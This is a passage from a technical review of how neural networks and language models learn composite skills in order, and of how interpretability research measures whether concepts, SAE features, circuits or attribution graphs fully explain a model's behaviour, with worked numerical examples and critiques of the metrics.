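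The researchers explain the sudden appearance of this last ability by saying that the scores for the parts multiply. An image of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, colour and shape are all right, so a model that scores 0.8 on each part scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, on the combination. As the score for each part rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the score for the combination rises from 0.13 to 0.86.

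They also give a simple model of the delay. If a network has a probability p of acquiring each of n parts at every step, and never loses one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, the probability reaches 90 percent after 45 steps for one part, 66 for three and 89 for ten. Each additional part delays the combination by less than the one before.

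Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Okawa and colleagues defined accuracy as the product of the probabilities that three classifiers gave to the right shape, colour and size, so the score could never exceed the lowest of the three. With an additive score, progress on the same images looked smooth. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole delay. The model could draw other shapes in blue long before it could draw a small blue triangle, so a model can learn to draw a part in one context before it can in another.

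The order was less regular on photographs of faces. One new combination of gender, smile and hair colour appeared before the combinations in the training set. The researchers attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

The training data can also reverse the order. Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, replaced images with clusters of points, one cluster per concept, each along its own axis. The network had to reproduce its input, and the test was a point that combined all the concepts. In their simplest case, a linear network with one layer, the error for each concept shrinks at a rate proportional to

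σ² + μ²/s,

where μ is the cluster's distance from the origin (the strength of the concept's signal), σ is its spread (the diversity of its examples) and s is the number of concepts.

If two concepts have signals of 1 and 2 and each has a spread of 0.05, their rates are about 0.5 and 2, so the network learns the second concept first. Raising the first concept's spread to 1.5 increases its rate to 2.75 and reverses the order. Neither concept is part of the other, so neither order shows that one must be learned before the other.

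It can also be hard to tell when a model has learned a combination. In deeper networks, the output for the test point first moved toward the right answer, then turned toward the training cluster with the strongest signal, and later came back. If a researcher dates learning to the first time accuracy passes a threshold, accuracy could still fall afterward.

### The implicit curriculum of language models

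In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for a common order in what language models learn from ordinary text. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis predicts that models learn a composite task no earlier than its parts, that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and that tasks a model represents in similar ways have similar learning curves.

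The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying, forming plurals and translating words, and 38 composites that chain simple tasks together. One composite translates a word into French and then capitalizes it, turning "hello" into "BONJOUR". They tested ten public models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each. The checkpoints covered up to the first trillion tokens of training. In the main analysis, they counted a task as learned when a model's accuracy on it first passed 80 percent.

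The order was similar across models. Copying came first, followed by changing letter case, then word forms such as plurals, and then translation. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81, even though the model families had different training data. But the average fell to 0.50 when "learned" meant reaching 80 percent of a model's own best accuracy on a task. Under that definition, a model whose accuracy peaks at 10 percent counts as having learned the task at 8 percent, when it still can't do it.

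The prediction about composites held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite appeared before one of its parts, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved finding a first letter, probably because the simple version of this task uses whole sentences ("the cat went up the tree" gives "t"), while the composites use single words. The composites may therefore contain an easier version of the first-letter task.

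Arithmetic also makes the prediction more likely to hold. A model that gets each of two steps right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets the composite right only 64 percent of the time. It would need about 89 percent on each step to reach 80 percent on the composite. Composites therefore tend to reach a fixed threshold later, even if the model can combine the steps as soon as it has learned them. In addition, 14 of the 38 composites involve spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on composites of this kind usually stayed at zero. If the count treats tasks that a model never learns as the last to appear, as the comparison across models does, these composites fit the prediction automatically.

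To test the third prediction, Liu and colleagues represented each task by a vector, an average of activations recorded just before the model answers. They used the similarity between vectors to predict a composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised the average error in predicted accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. Learning to combine steps therefore seems partly separate from learning the steps themselves, and seems to be shared across composite tasks.

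The study is observational and uses models that others had trained. It shows that models usually learn ordinary plurals before plurals in capitals, but not that a model with no practice at ordinary plurals would take longer to learn the capitalised ones.

### A control for difficulty

An experiment in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Physics of Skill Learning*, does change what the network learns. It uses parity, which is 1 if an odd number of bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A small network received strings of 32 bits and had to answer three questions about each:

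- y₁: the parity of bits 1 and 2
- y₂: the parity of bits 3 and 4
- y₃: the parity of bits 1 to 4

The answer to the third question is the parity of the first two answers. If the first four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, then y₁ is 1, y₂ is 0 and y₃ is 1.

The network began to learn the four-bit parity right after it had mastered both halves. It may have built the larger parity from the halves, but parities of more bits are also much harder to learn, so the four-bit parity would probably have come last anyway.

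To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the third question with the parity of bits 5 to 8. The new question was just as hard, and the network still trained on y₁ and y₂ alongside it, but y₁ and y₂ were no longer its halves.

| Four-bit parity | Does the network also train on its halves? | When the network learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 to 4 | Yes | Right after the halves |
| Bits 5 to 8 | No | Much later |

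Difficulty is the same in both rows, so it can't explain the gap between them. Training on the halves must have helped, but it wasn't necessary, because the network also learned the control, only more slowly.

The experiment doesn't show how the halves helped. The network may have computed y₃ from y₁ and y₂, or the halves may only have helped it find the right four bits among 35,960 possible sets of four. Researchers could test this by replacing the halves with two other questions, whether bits 1 and 2 are both 1 and whether bits 3 and 4 are both 1. These questions involve the same four bits, but their answers don't determine the parity. If the network still learned the four-bit parity early, finding the right bits would be enough to explain why the halves helped.

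Without a control, even a network learning one skill right after another is poor evidence that the first skill helped it learn the second. *Physics of Skill Learning* also describes a network trained on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common in the training data as the other. The network began to make rapid progress on the rare task only when it had finished learning the common one.

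The researchers explain this as competition between the tasks. Many training methods adjust each weight by an amount that depends little on how strongly the data push it. In the extreme case, only the direction of the combined push matters. If the common task pushes a weight up with a strength of 1 and the rare task pushes it down with a strength of 0.1, the weight goes up. Once the network has learned the common task, that push disappears and the weight goes down. The rare task therefore seems to depend on the common one, although it uses nothing the network learned from it.

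In *Logic Before Language* (August 2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino tested on a larger scale whether learning one thing first helps a model learn others. They trained a language model with 254 million parameters on formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They gave comparison models either the same amount of initial training on different symbolic tasks or no initial training. They scored the models on 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum study.

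| Training before ordinary text | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% |

The extra training alone can't explain the advantage, since sorting and set operations brought no benefit. Logic wasn't necessary, because the model without it learned much the same skills, but less well. It is unclear which concept helped, since a logical derivation involves variables, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", and long chains of steps. To find out, researchers could remove these from the derivations one at a time and repeat the training.

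### Slow to learn, or undetermined by the data?

If a network fails to learn a combination, it may need more training, or data it doesn't have. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (September 2026) shows how to tell which it needs in simple linear networks. The networks place each person at a point and represent each relation as a displacement, so the fact that Bob is Ann's parent becomes "Ann + parent = Bob".

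Suppose a network learns three facts:

Ann + parent = Bob

Bob + brother = Carl

Dan + uncle = Ed

As in the earlier example of uncles, these facts don't determine the composition. The network can fit the third fact with any displacement for "uncle" by moving Dan or Ed, so more training on the same facts won't help. But if the network also learns that Ann + uncle = Carl, then "uncle" must equal "parent" plus "brother" in every family.

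The general theory writes each fact as a row of a matrix A, with +1 for the starting person and the relation, −1 for the person reached, and 0 elsewhere. The eigenvectors of AᵀA, divided by the number of training constraints, are combinations of points and displacements that a network with one layer learns independently of one another. The error in each combination shrinks in proportion to

e^(−λt/τ),

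where λ is its eigenvalue, t is the training time and τ sets the time scale. With an eigenvalue of 1, the error falls to one percent of its initial size after 4.6 units of τ. With an eigenvalue of 0.01, this takes 460 units, and with an eigenvalue of 0, the error never changes.

The data determine a composition only if the difference between "uncle" and "parent + brother" contains no combination with an eigenvalue of zero. If all the eigenvalues involved are positive, the composition will appear after enough training, even if some are small. If one is zero, a new fact must be added to the data to determine the composition.

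In the first test of the theory, networks learned 16 compositions with different amounts of supporting data. One-layer networks took between 4,000 and 21,438 passes through the data to learn each one. The theory predicted these times almost exactly from only the training facts and the networks' initial weights. Networks with three layers learned all 16 at nearly the same time, so the order of learning depends on the network as well as the data.

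In the second test, the training facts left a composition undetermined. Two copies of each trained network were then trained further, one of them with a single added linking fact, like the one about Ann's uncle. After 2,000 more passes, the one-layer networks with the linking fact were right on 77.4 percent of new examples, and the deeper networks with it were right on 100 percent. The copies without it were right on 3 to 11 percent. The difference must come from the linking fact, because both copies started with the same weights.

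In a third test, networks learned two separate sets of facts that used the same relations. A single fact linking the two sets allowed the networks to answer 78 to 80 of 80 questions across the sets, compared with fewer than one without the link. While fitting the two sets together, 468 of 600 networks began to get at least one of the original facts wrong, and all but one of these networks recovered.

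This is the strongest evidence here for necessity, but the networks needed a fact, not a concept. They had already learned "parent", "brother" and "uncle" as separate relations. A network that favours simple solutions might learn the right composition without the linking fact, even though the data don't require that composition, but the networks in this study rarely did.

The theory doesn't cover nonlinear networks such as language models, and results from the diffusion models suggest caution in extending it to them. In one of Okawa and colleagues' training sets, small shapes were always triangles. When they prompted the model for a small circle, it drew a small triangle. They then trained it further on the missing combinations, but it either kept making the mistake or lost some of what it had learned. A nonlinear network may therefore need training on the missing combinations before it learns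 the wrong association.

### Do related concepts help or hinder each other?

*How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* found that training on related concepts together made learning harder, even if one concept can help a network learn another. The study took facts about real concepts, such as that a dog can run, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones so that the models couldn't already know the answers. It then trained models on each target concept together with the 100 most similar, 100 moderately similar or 100 least similar concepts. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to the right answer when the questions had new wording.

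| Model | Most related | Moderately related | Least related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.575 | 0.672 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.754 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.781 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.881 |

All four models did worst when they learned concepts alongside closely related ones. The row for Llama 3.1 8B comes from a harder version with groups of 20, because with groups of 100 its scores were all between 0.85 and 0.87. In this model and Qwen3 4B, the gap was widest partway through training and then narrowed, so related concepts mainly slowed their learning.

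Similar concepts often have facts with the same answers, which might have caused the confusion. A repeat of the GPT-2 experiment therefore used companion concepts whose answers shared no words with the target's, and gave every group the same mix of relations, such as "is a" and "is used for". The least related concepts still led to a probability 11.6 percentage points higher than the most related ones. Shared words had helped slightly, since removing them from the related group lowered the score by 2.2 points.

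Why related concepts interfere is less clear. Related concepts shared more of the model's connections than unrelated concepts did, so they may compete for those connections. Their directions may also overlap, as in geometric interference, but the study didn't measure this. The model may also spread its probability over several similar answers. If one invented animal sleeps on a sofa and another on an armchair, the model may give some probability to each piece of furniture for both animals. Researchers could test this by checking which wrong answers gain probability.

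The comparison also lacks a group that learned the target concept alone, so we can't tell whether related concepts hinder learning or unrelated concepts help it.

Training on unrelated material can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on what it learned earlier. In another experiment, GPT-2 Large learned recent facts about the world and then trained on invented biographies. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts fell from 92.2 to 40.0 percent. On a stricter test, where the model had to produce the answer, accuracy fell to 1.9 percent. Accuracy on the stricter test was 60.9 percent when the biographies were mixed with training examples for a randomly chosen tenth of the earlier concepts.

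The study also reports that models forget more about the concepts they learned most strongly, but part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured. Learning is the score after the first stage minus the score before it, and forgetting is the score after the first stage minus the score after the second. Because the score after the first stage counts toward both, learning and forgetting would have a correlation of 0.5 even if the three scores varied independently and by equal amounts.

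### How training on one kind of fact can help another

The same study found that one kind of knowledge could help a model learn another. It divided the facts into five kinds, such as a thing's category, its synonyms and opposites, and its properties and uses. One model was trained on one kind and then on another. A comparison model was trained on the biographies for the same number of steps, and then on the same second kind.

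Facts about properties and uses helped models learn categories and synonyms, but the benefit in the opposite direction was much weaker. Facts about parts and wholes gained little from most other kinds. Training on categories first raised the score on synonyms and opposites by 63.74 percent, according to the study's formula:

(score after related training − score after biographies) ÷ |score after biographies|.

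The 64 percent gain is in the model's scores, not in the number of facts it learned. The scores are logits, which a model converts into probabilities, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and its only rival has 8, which gives the right answer a probability of 88 percent. If training raises the logits to 16 and 14, the probability is still 88 percent, but the formula shows a gain of 60 percent.

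The formula can also exaggerate a real improvement. If the right answer's logit rises from 10 to 12 while the rival's stays at 8, the right answer's probability rises from 88 to 98 percent, and the formula gives a gain of 20 percent. Subtracting 9 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, but the formula then gives a gain of 200 percent, because the right answer's logit rises from 1 to 3. The formula should therefore use probabilities, or the difference between the right answer's logit and those of its rivals. The study did report probabilities for the interference experiment, where moving from the most related to the least related companions raised GPT-2's average logit by 13 percent and its average probability by 32 percent.

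If the help is real, it doesn't contradict the interference, because the model had different tasks in the two experiments. In the interference experiment, it learned about many similar concepts at once and had to give different answers to similar questions. In the other, it learned one kind of fact and then another, probably about the same invented concepts. A model that knows an invented word refers to an animal has fewer plausible synonyms to choose from. Chen and colleagues found similar help when they trained a model to write questions in Spanish. Its error was 4.1 percent lower when three-quarters of the training examples involved writing questions in English or answering questions in either language. Much of what the model learned from those examples also applied to the Spanish task.

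The first stage may have helped only because it made the model familiar with the invented names, which the biographies didn't contain. Researchers could check this by keeping the same names in the first stage but scrambling the facts. They could also train one model on two sets of facts together, a second on the same sets one after the other, and a third on only the target facts. Comparing the three would show whether timing or the relation between the facts determines if they help or hinder each other.

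## How much of a model's behaviour does a set of concepts explain?

Researchers can show that two concepts interact in a model without knowing how much of the model's behaviour the two account for. Completeness is the share of the model's behaviour that a set of concepts reproduces. Published figures range from under 40 percent to over 100 percent, but most can't be compared because they rest on different definitions of both "behaviour" and "nothing explained".

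### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for classifiers. They start from a set of concept directions at one layer and calculate the score in four steps:

1. Take the dot product of each activation with each concept's direction, and set values below a threshold to zero. The results are the concept scores.
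2. Train a mapping that turns the concept scores back into a full activation.
3. Run the model's remaining layers on that activation and record how often the classification is correct.
4. Rescale this accuracy so that random guessing gives 0 and the full model gives 1.

The last step uses the formula

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so chance accuracy is 0.10. If the model's accuracy is 0.90 and the accuracy from concepts is 0.70, the score is (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75.

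In one test, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Yeh and colleagues searched for concept directions that were easy to interpret and had a high completeness score, and found a set of four concepts that scored 0.97. Two matched mostly negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. A high score is easier to reach on this task than on most, because a single number for how positive a review is would be enough to classify it.

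The score compares the classifications with the true labels, not with the model's answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time may agree on only 80 percent of inputs, if they make their mistakes on different inputs. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) used a related score for graph neural networks, which classify the points in a web of connections. They grouped activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and trained a decision tree to predict a point's label from its cluster. The score was the tree's accuracy, without rescaling. On a dataset of small grids attached to a larger graph, the concepts scored 1.000, while the model's accuracy was 0.952. If both figures describe the same points, the tree gave the right answer wherever the model gave a wrong one, so the concepts don't explain the model's mistakes. On a dataset of Reddit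 discussions, the concepts scored 0.967 and the model 0.899.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, avoid this problem by replacing the true labels with the model's own answers. In their example, researchers can find out how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decision without knowing whether the applicant later repaid the loan.

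A second problem is that the mapping can do processing that the concepts leave out. Yeh and colleagues used a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for the mapping. Suppose a model reports whether two switches are in different positions, and a researcher's only concepts are the two positions. The mapping can compare the positions and write the answer into the activation, so the remaining layers only have to pass it on. The concepts then score 1, even though they don't explain how the model compares the positions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), a later review, describes the accuracy in the formula as that of "the best possible classifier when only given concept scores".

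A high score therefore means that the concepts contain enough information to predict the answer, whether or not the model uses them. Feng and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, where the score before rescaling depends only on how often the concept and the answer occur together. If a model answers "zebra" for 90 percent of images with stripes and 10 percent of images without, the presence or absence of stripes predicts its answer 90 percent of the time. The figure would be the same if the model ignored stripes and gave the same answers by recognising manes.

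Yeh and colleagues mention that the mapping can also be linear. Reporting results for both a linear and a flexible mapping would show how much the score depends on processing added by the mapping.

### Bounds from reconstruction error

In September 2026, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) published *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, which connects completeness to how well concepts reconstruct activations. An encoder turns an activation into concept values, and a decoder turns the values back into an activation. The framework defines three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

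- Reconstruction error is the difference between the original activation and the decoder's version.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the model's original output and its output when the remaining layers run on the decoder's version.
- Incompleteness is the smallest error with which any function at all could predict the model's original output from the concept values.

The three are related by

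incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where L is the largest factor by which the remaining layers can magnify a change in the activation. If L is 3 and the reconstruction error is 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 0.6. Incompleteness can't exceed the fidelity error because the decoder followed by the remaining layers is one of the functions that could predict the output.

Kůr and colleagues tested how tight these limits are on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five different methods. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit at the second-to-last layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that barely affect the output, whereas L describes the direction that affects it most. A poor reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are incomplete.

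This framework compares outputs with other outputs, so it doesn't depend on the true labels. The flexible mapping is still a problem in principle, because incompleteness allows any function. It made little difference in the ResNet-50 test, where functions fitted to the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9 percent. The limits also apply regardless of what the concepts mean. For example, an encoder that copies the activation has no reconstruction error and is perfectly complete, but it explains nothing.

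Kůr and colleagues treat it as a separate matter whether the contributions of individual concepts add up to the output. They call this attribution completeness. The explanation then has the form

output ≈ baseline + contribution of concept 1 + … + contribution of concept k,

and its error is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which measures how far the contributions are from adding up to the reconstructed output. The additivity error is zero if the decoder and the remaining layers together compute a weighted sum plus a constant. This holds for a linear decoder just before a classifier's final layer. With a nonlinear decoder, the theoretical limit was hundreds or thousands of times the actual error, so it guarantees little.

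### Loss recovered

Language models predict the next word rather than a class, so researchers usually measure their performance by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. To test an SAE, they replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and see how much the loss rises. They often report the result as the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with SAE) / (baseline loss − original loss).

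The baseline is the loss after researchers destroy the information in the activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces each activation with zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces it with the average activation, on the grounds that zeros put the network into a state it never encounters in normal use. Using the average gives a harder baseline to beat, because the average still contains whatever most inputs have in common.

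Suppose a model's loss is 2.8 and rises to 3.0 with the SAE in place.

| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.0 | 7.0/7.2 = 97% |
| Average activation | 5.0 | 2.0/2.2 = 91% |

The SAE and the damage it does are the same in both rows. The rise of 0.2 doesn't depend on a baseline, so papers should report it as well.

The rise in loss can also be expressed as an equivalent reduction in training compute. Suppose models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 3.3, 3.0 and 2.8. A model whose loss rises from 2.8 to 3.0 then performs like one trained with a tenth of the compute, which sounds much worse than 97 percent of the loss recovered. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, used this measure for SAEs trained on a late layer of GPT-4. With the largest SAE (16 million features), GPT-4 predicted text about as well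 as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

### What the features leave out

Researchers also report the share of activation variance that an SAE reconstructs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, November 2026) showed that this figure can be almost meaningless. Language models produce a few enormous values that can be much the same for every input. As a result, a single direction contains 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. An SAE that reconstructs this direction gets a high score even if it does poorly on everything else.

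When one direction holds most of the variance in a model's activations, an SAE can explain nearly all of the total variance but much less of the rest. If that direction has 99 of 100 units of variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly but misses 0.3 of the remaining unit explains 99.7 percent of the total and only 70 percent of the rest. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 percent. In Gemma Scope 2, a recent public collection of SAEs, the unexplained share is about 2.1 times as large outside the main direction as it is overall. Rescaling the activations greatly reduces the problem in some other collections.

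To address this, Delisle and Tan remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error in the remaining variance by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 percent in the other models tested, which leaves much of the variance unexplained. The features in attribution graphs also leave some unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues report an average reconstruction error of 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features.

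The missing part has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides it into features that a larger dictionary would add, error that a linear function of the activation can predict, and nonlinear error. A large part of the error was linearly predictable. Inputs that a small SAE reconstructed badly also tended to be hard for a large one. Searching for better feature strengths raised the share of variance explained but barely reduced the nonlinear error, so poor encoding doesn't account for most of it.

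*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) suggests that some of the linear error comes from training one SAE on every kind of text. SAEs trained only on Gemma-2-9B's activations on clinical text left less error than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently missed linear structure that a specialised SAE could represent.

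The gap matters because concepts can interact through the part of the activation that no feature represents. In Li's experiments on SAE graphs, changes in this part cancelled much of the apparent change in the features.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part kept its random starting values, or stayed close to them. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at detecting concepts in only 21 and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20.

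### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit explains one task rather than all of a model's activity, so researchers can test it by removing everything else. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small, set the standard for this test. In its task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and has to supply "Mary", the name that appears only once. The circuit for this task contains 26 attention heads. To remove a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps information about grammar but removes information about which name is repeated.

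They proposed three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs the task about as well as the full model.
- Completeness: the circuit and the full model still perform similarly after the same heads have been removed from both, whichever of the circuit's heads those are.
- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some situation in which removing it clearly changes the result.

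The full model scored the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 3.56. The circuit's margin differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's performance. Every head also passed the minimality test, although some changed the margin by only about 1 percent.

Completeness is the hardest of the three. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing that route from both leaves the circuit with nothing while the full model still succeeds. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model produced only small differences between them. A search for the worst case found a set whose removal produced a difference of 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original margin. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and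 the heads that oppose the right answer, differed from the full model by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the larger circuit, but it was easier to prove incomplete.

The 87 percent figure also depends on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running normally when they tested the 26 heads, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

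Later studies use "completeness" differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a verb agreement benchmark in which completeness refers to how well the model performs without the circuit, so a good circuit has low completeness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats completeness as another name for necessity, and also looks for performance near zero once the circuit is removed. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls a similar measure "kill", which equals 1 if removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every component under study. In the example with two identical routes, a circuit containing only one route has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0.

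*MIB*, the benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits at many sizes and summarises the results in two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. If faithfulness is 0.5 over the smaller half of the sizes and 1.5 over the larger half, the ratio is 1.0, the same as for perfect circuits. The distance is 0.5 instead of 0 because the circuits never match the model.

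Faithfulness above 1 occurs in practice. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Keeping 79 attention heads preserved about 60 percent of the model's margin for the right answer, while keeping 189 heads produced a larger margin than the intact model's. A circuit can exceed the full model's margin if it leaves out heads that reduce it, but the circuit then fails to explain why the full model's margin is smaller. The study replaced the other heads' outputs only at the position where the model gives its answer, so the percentages don't cover how the model processes the examples earlier in the prompt.

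A high faithfulness figure can also be a target that researchers set in advance. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and two other models. It enlarged each circuit until faithfulness reached 85 percent, so the informative result is how large the circuit had to be.

Even for circuits of the same size, faithfulness can also vary widely with the prompts researchers use to find the circuit and those they use to test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits on several versions of the task with two names, keeping 5 percent of the model's connections. A circuit found on the basic version had a faithfulness of 0.07 on that version, −0.41 when the prompts contained filler and −0.62 when they contained three people. A negative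 score means the circuit did worse than the baseline. This circuit was poor even on the prompts used to find it, but a circuit found on prompts about letters scored 0.40 on its own prompts and 0.42 on the basic version.

Comparing a circuit with random ones is a useful but weak test, because a circuit that explains a tenth of a model's behaviour could pass it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat each of 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

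### Scores for attribution graphs

An attribution graph contains error terms for whatever its features miss. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the influence in the graph comes from these terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or from the words of the prompt, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score is the share of the total influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term.

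The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, the completeness score is 0.80 for a path of any length, but after three steps only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

| Features in the graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
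| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues chose as representative. The two kinds of graph have almost the same completeness, but the cross-layer graph has a much higher replacement score, probably mostly because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the other. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer graph and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the other, both close to the replacement scores in the table.

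Making a graph small enough to read lowers its score. One graph, for a prompt about an acronym, had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the paper show even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

Completeness measures influence inside a graph that treats attention patterns as given, with no penalty for failing to explain them, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the features reproduce 80 percent of the model's behaviour. The error terms guarantee that the graph matches the model's output, but only on the input that produced them, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes. Running the features without these terms is therefore a better test of behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the 18-layer model and got the same next word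 half the time. They used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

### Why individual shares need not add up

All these measures apply to a set of concepts as a whole. Interactions between concepts can make it misleading to give each one its own share of a behaviour, such as 30 percent for one and 20 percent for another. Suppose the full behaviour has a value of 1, and researchers measure how much of it they get from concept A alone, from concept B alone and from both together.

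| Rule | A alone | B alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If a behaviour requires both of two concepts, neither explains any of it alone, but together they explain all of it. A researcher who tested concepts one at a time and kept only those with a positive score would discard both. If either concept is enough to produce the behaviour, each explains all of it alone, so their shares add up to 200 percent.

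Yeh and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd. If each of ten concepts is present half the time, independently of the others, someone who knows only nine of them can do no better than guess the answer. The nine have a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1. A score that stays low as researchers add concepts therefore doesn't prove that those concepts are irrelevant.

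The last two rows of the table reverse if researchers measure each concept by the drop when they remove it from the full set, as in other ablation studies. Reporting both the gain from each concept alone and the loss from removing it would reveal many such interactions.

Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the completeness score among the concepts, so the shares should add up to the total. For the film reviews, the four shares were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 rather than the reported total of 0.97. The shares also don't rank the concepts by their effect on the model. Adding phrases typical of the first concept to reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding phrases typical of the second lowered it only to 0.364, even though the second concept has the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept detects mildly negative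 reviews that the first one misses.

Circuits have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of non-uniqueness, in which two circuits are both faithful on a task but share few connections. If each preserves 90 percent of a model's accuracy, the two percentages can't be added together, and neither circuit is the only explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tries to separate such cases by sorting a circuit's connections into AND gates, OR gates and gates that simply add.

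### What a percentage has to state

A percentage is hard to interpret unless researchers state which behaviour they measured, on which inputs and against what baseline, how they mapped concepts to outputs, and what they did with the remaining error. The table gives these details for three published percentages.

| | Yeh and colleagues: 0.97 | Wang and colleagues: 87% | Ameisen and colleagues: 0.80 |
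|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Correct labels | Margin between two names | None directly, only influence within a graph |
| Inputs | Film reviews | Sentences from 15 templates | One prompt |
| Baseline | Random guessing | A margin of zero, with average outputs for removed heads | No influence |
| Mapping | Trained network with 500 hidden units | None | Cross-layer transcoder, with attention held fixed |
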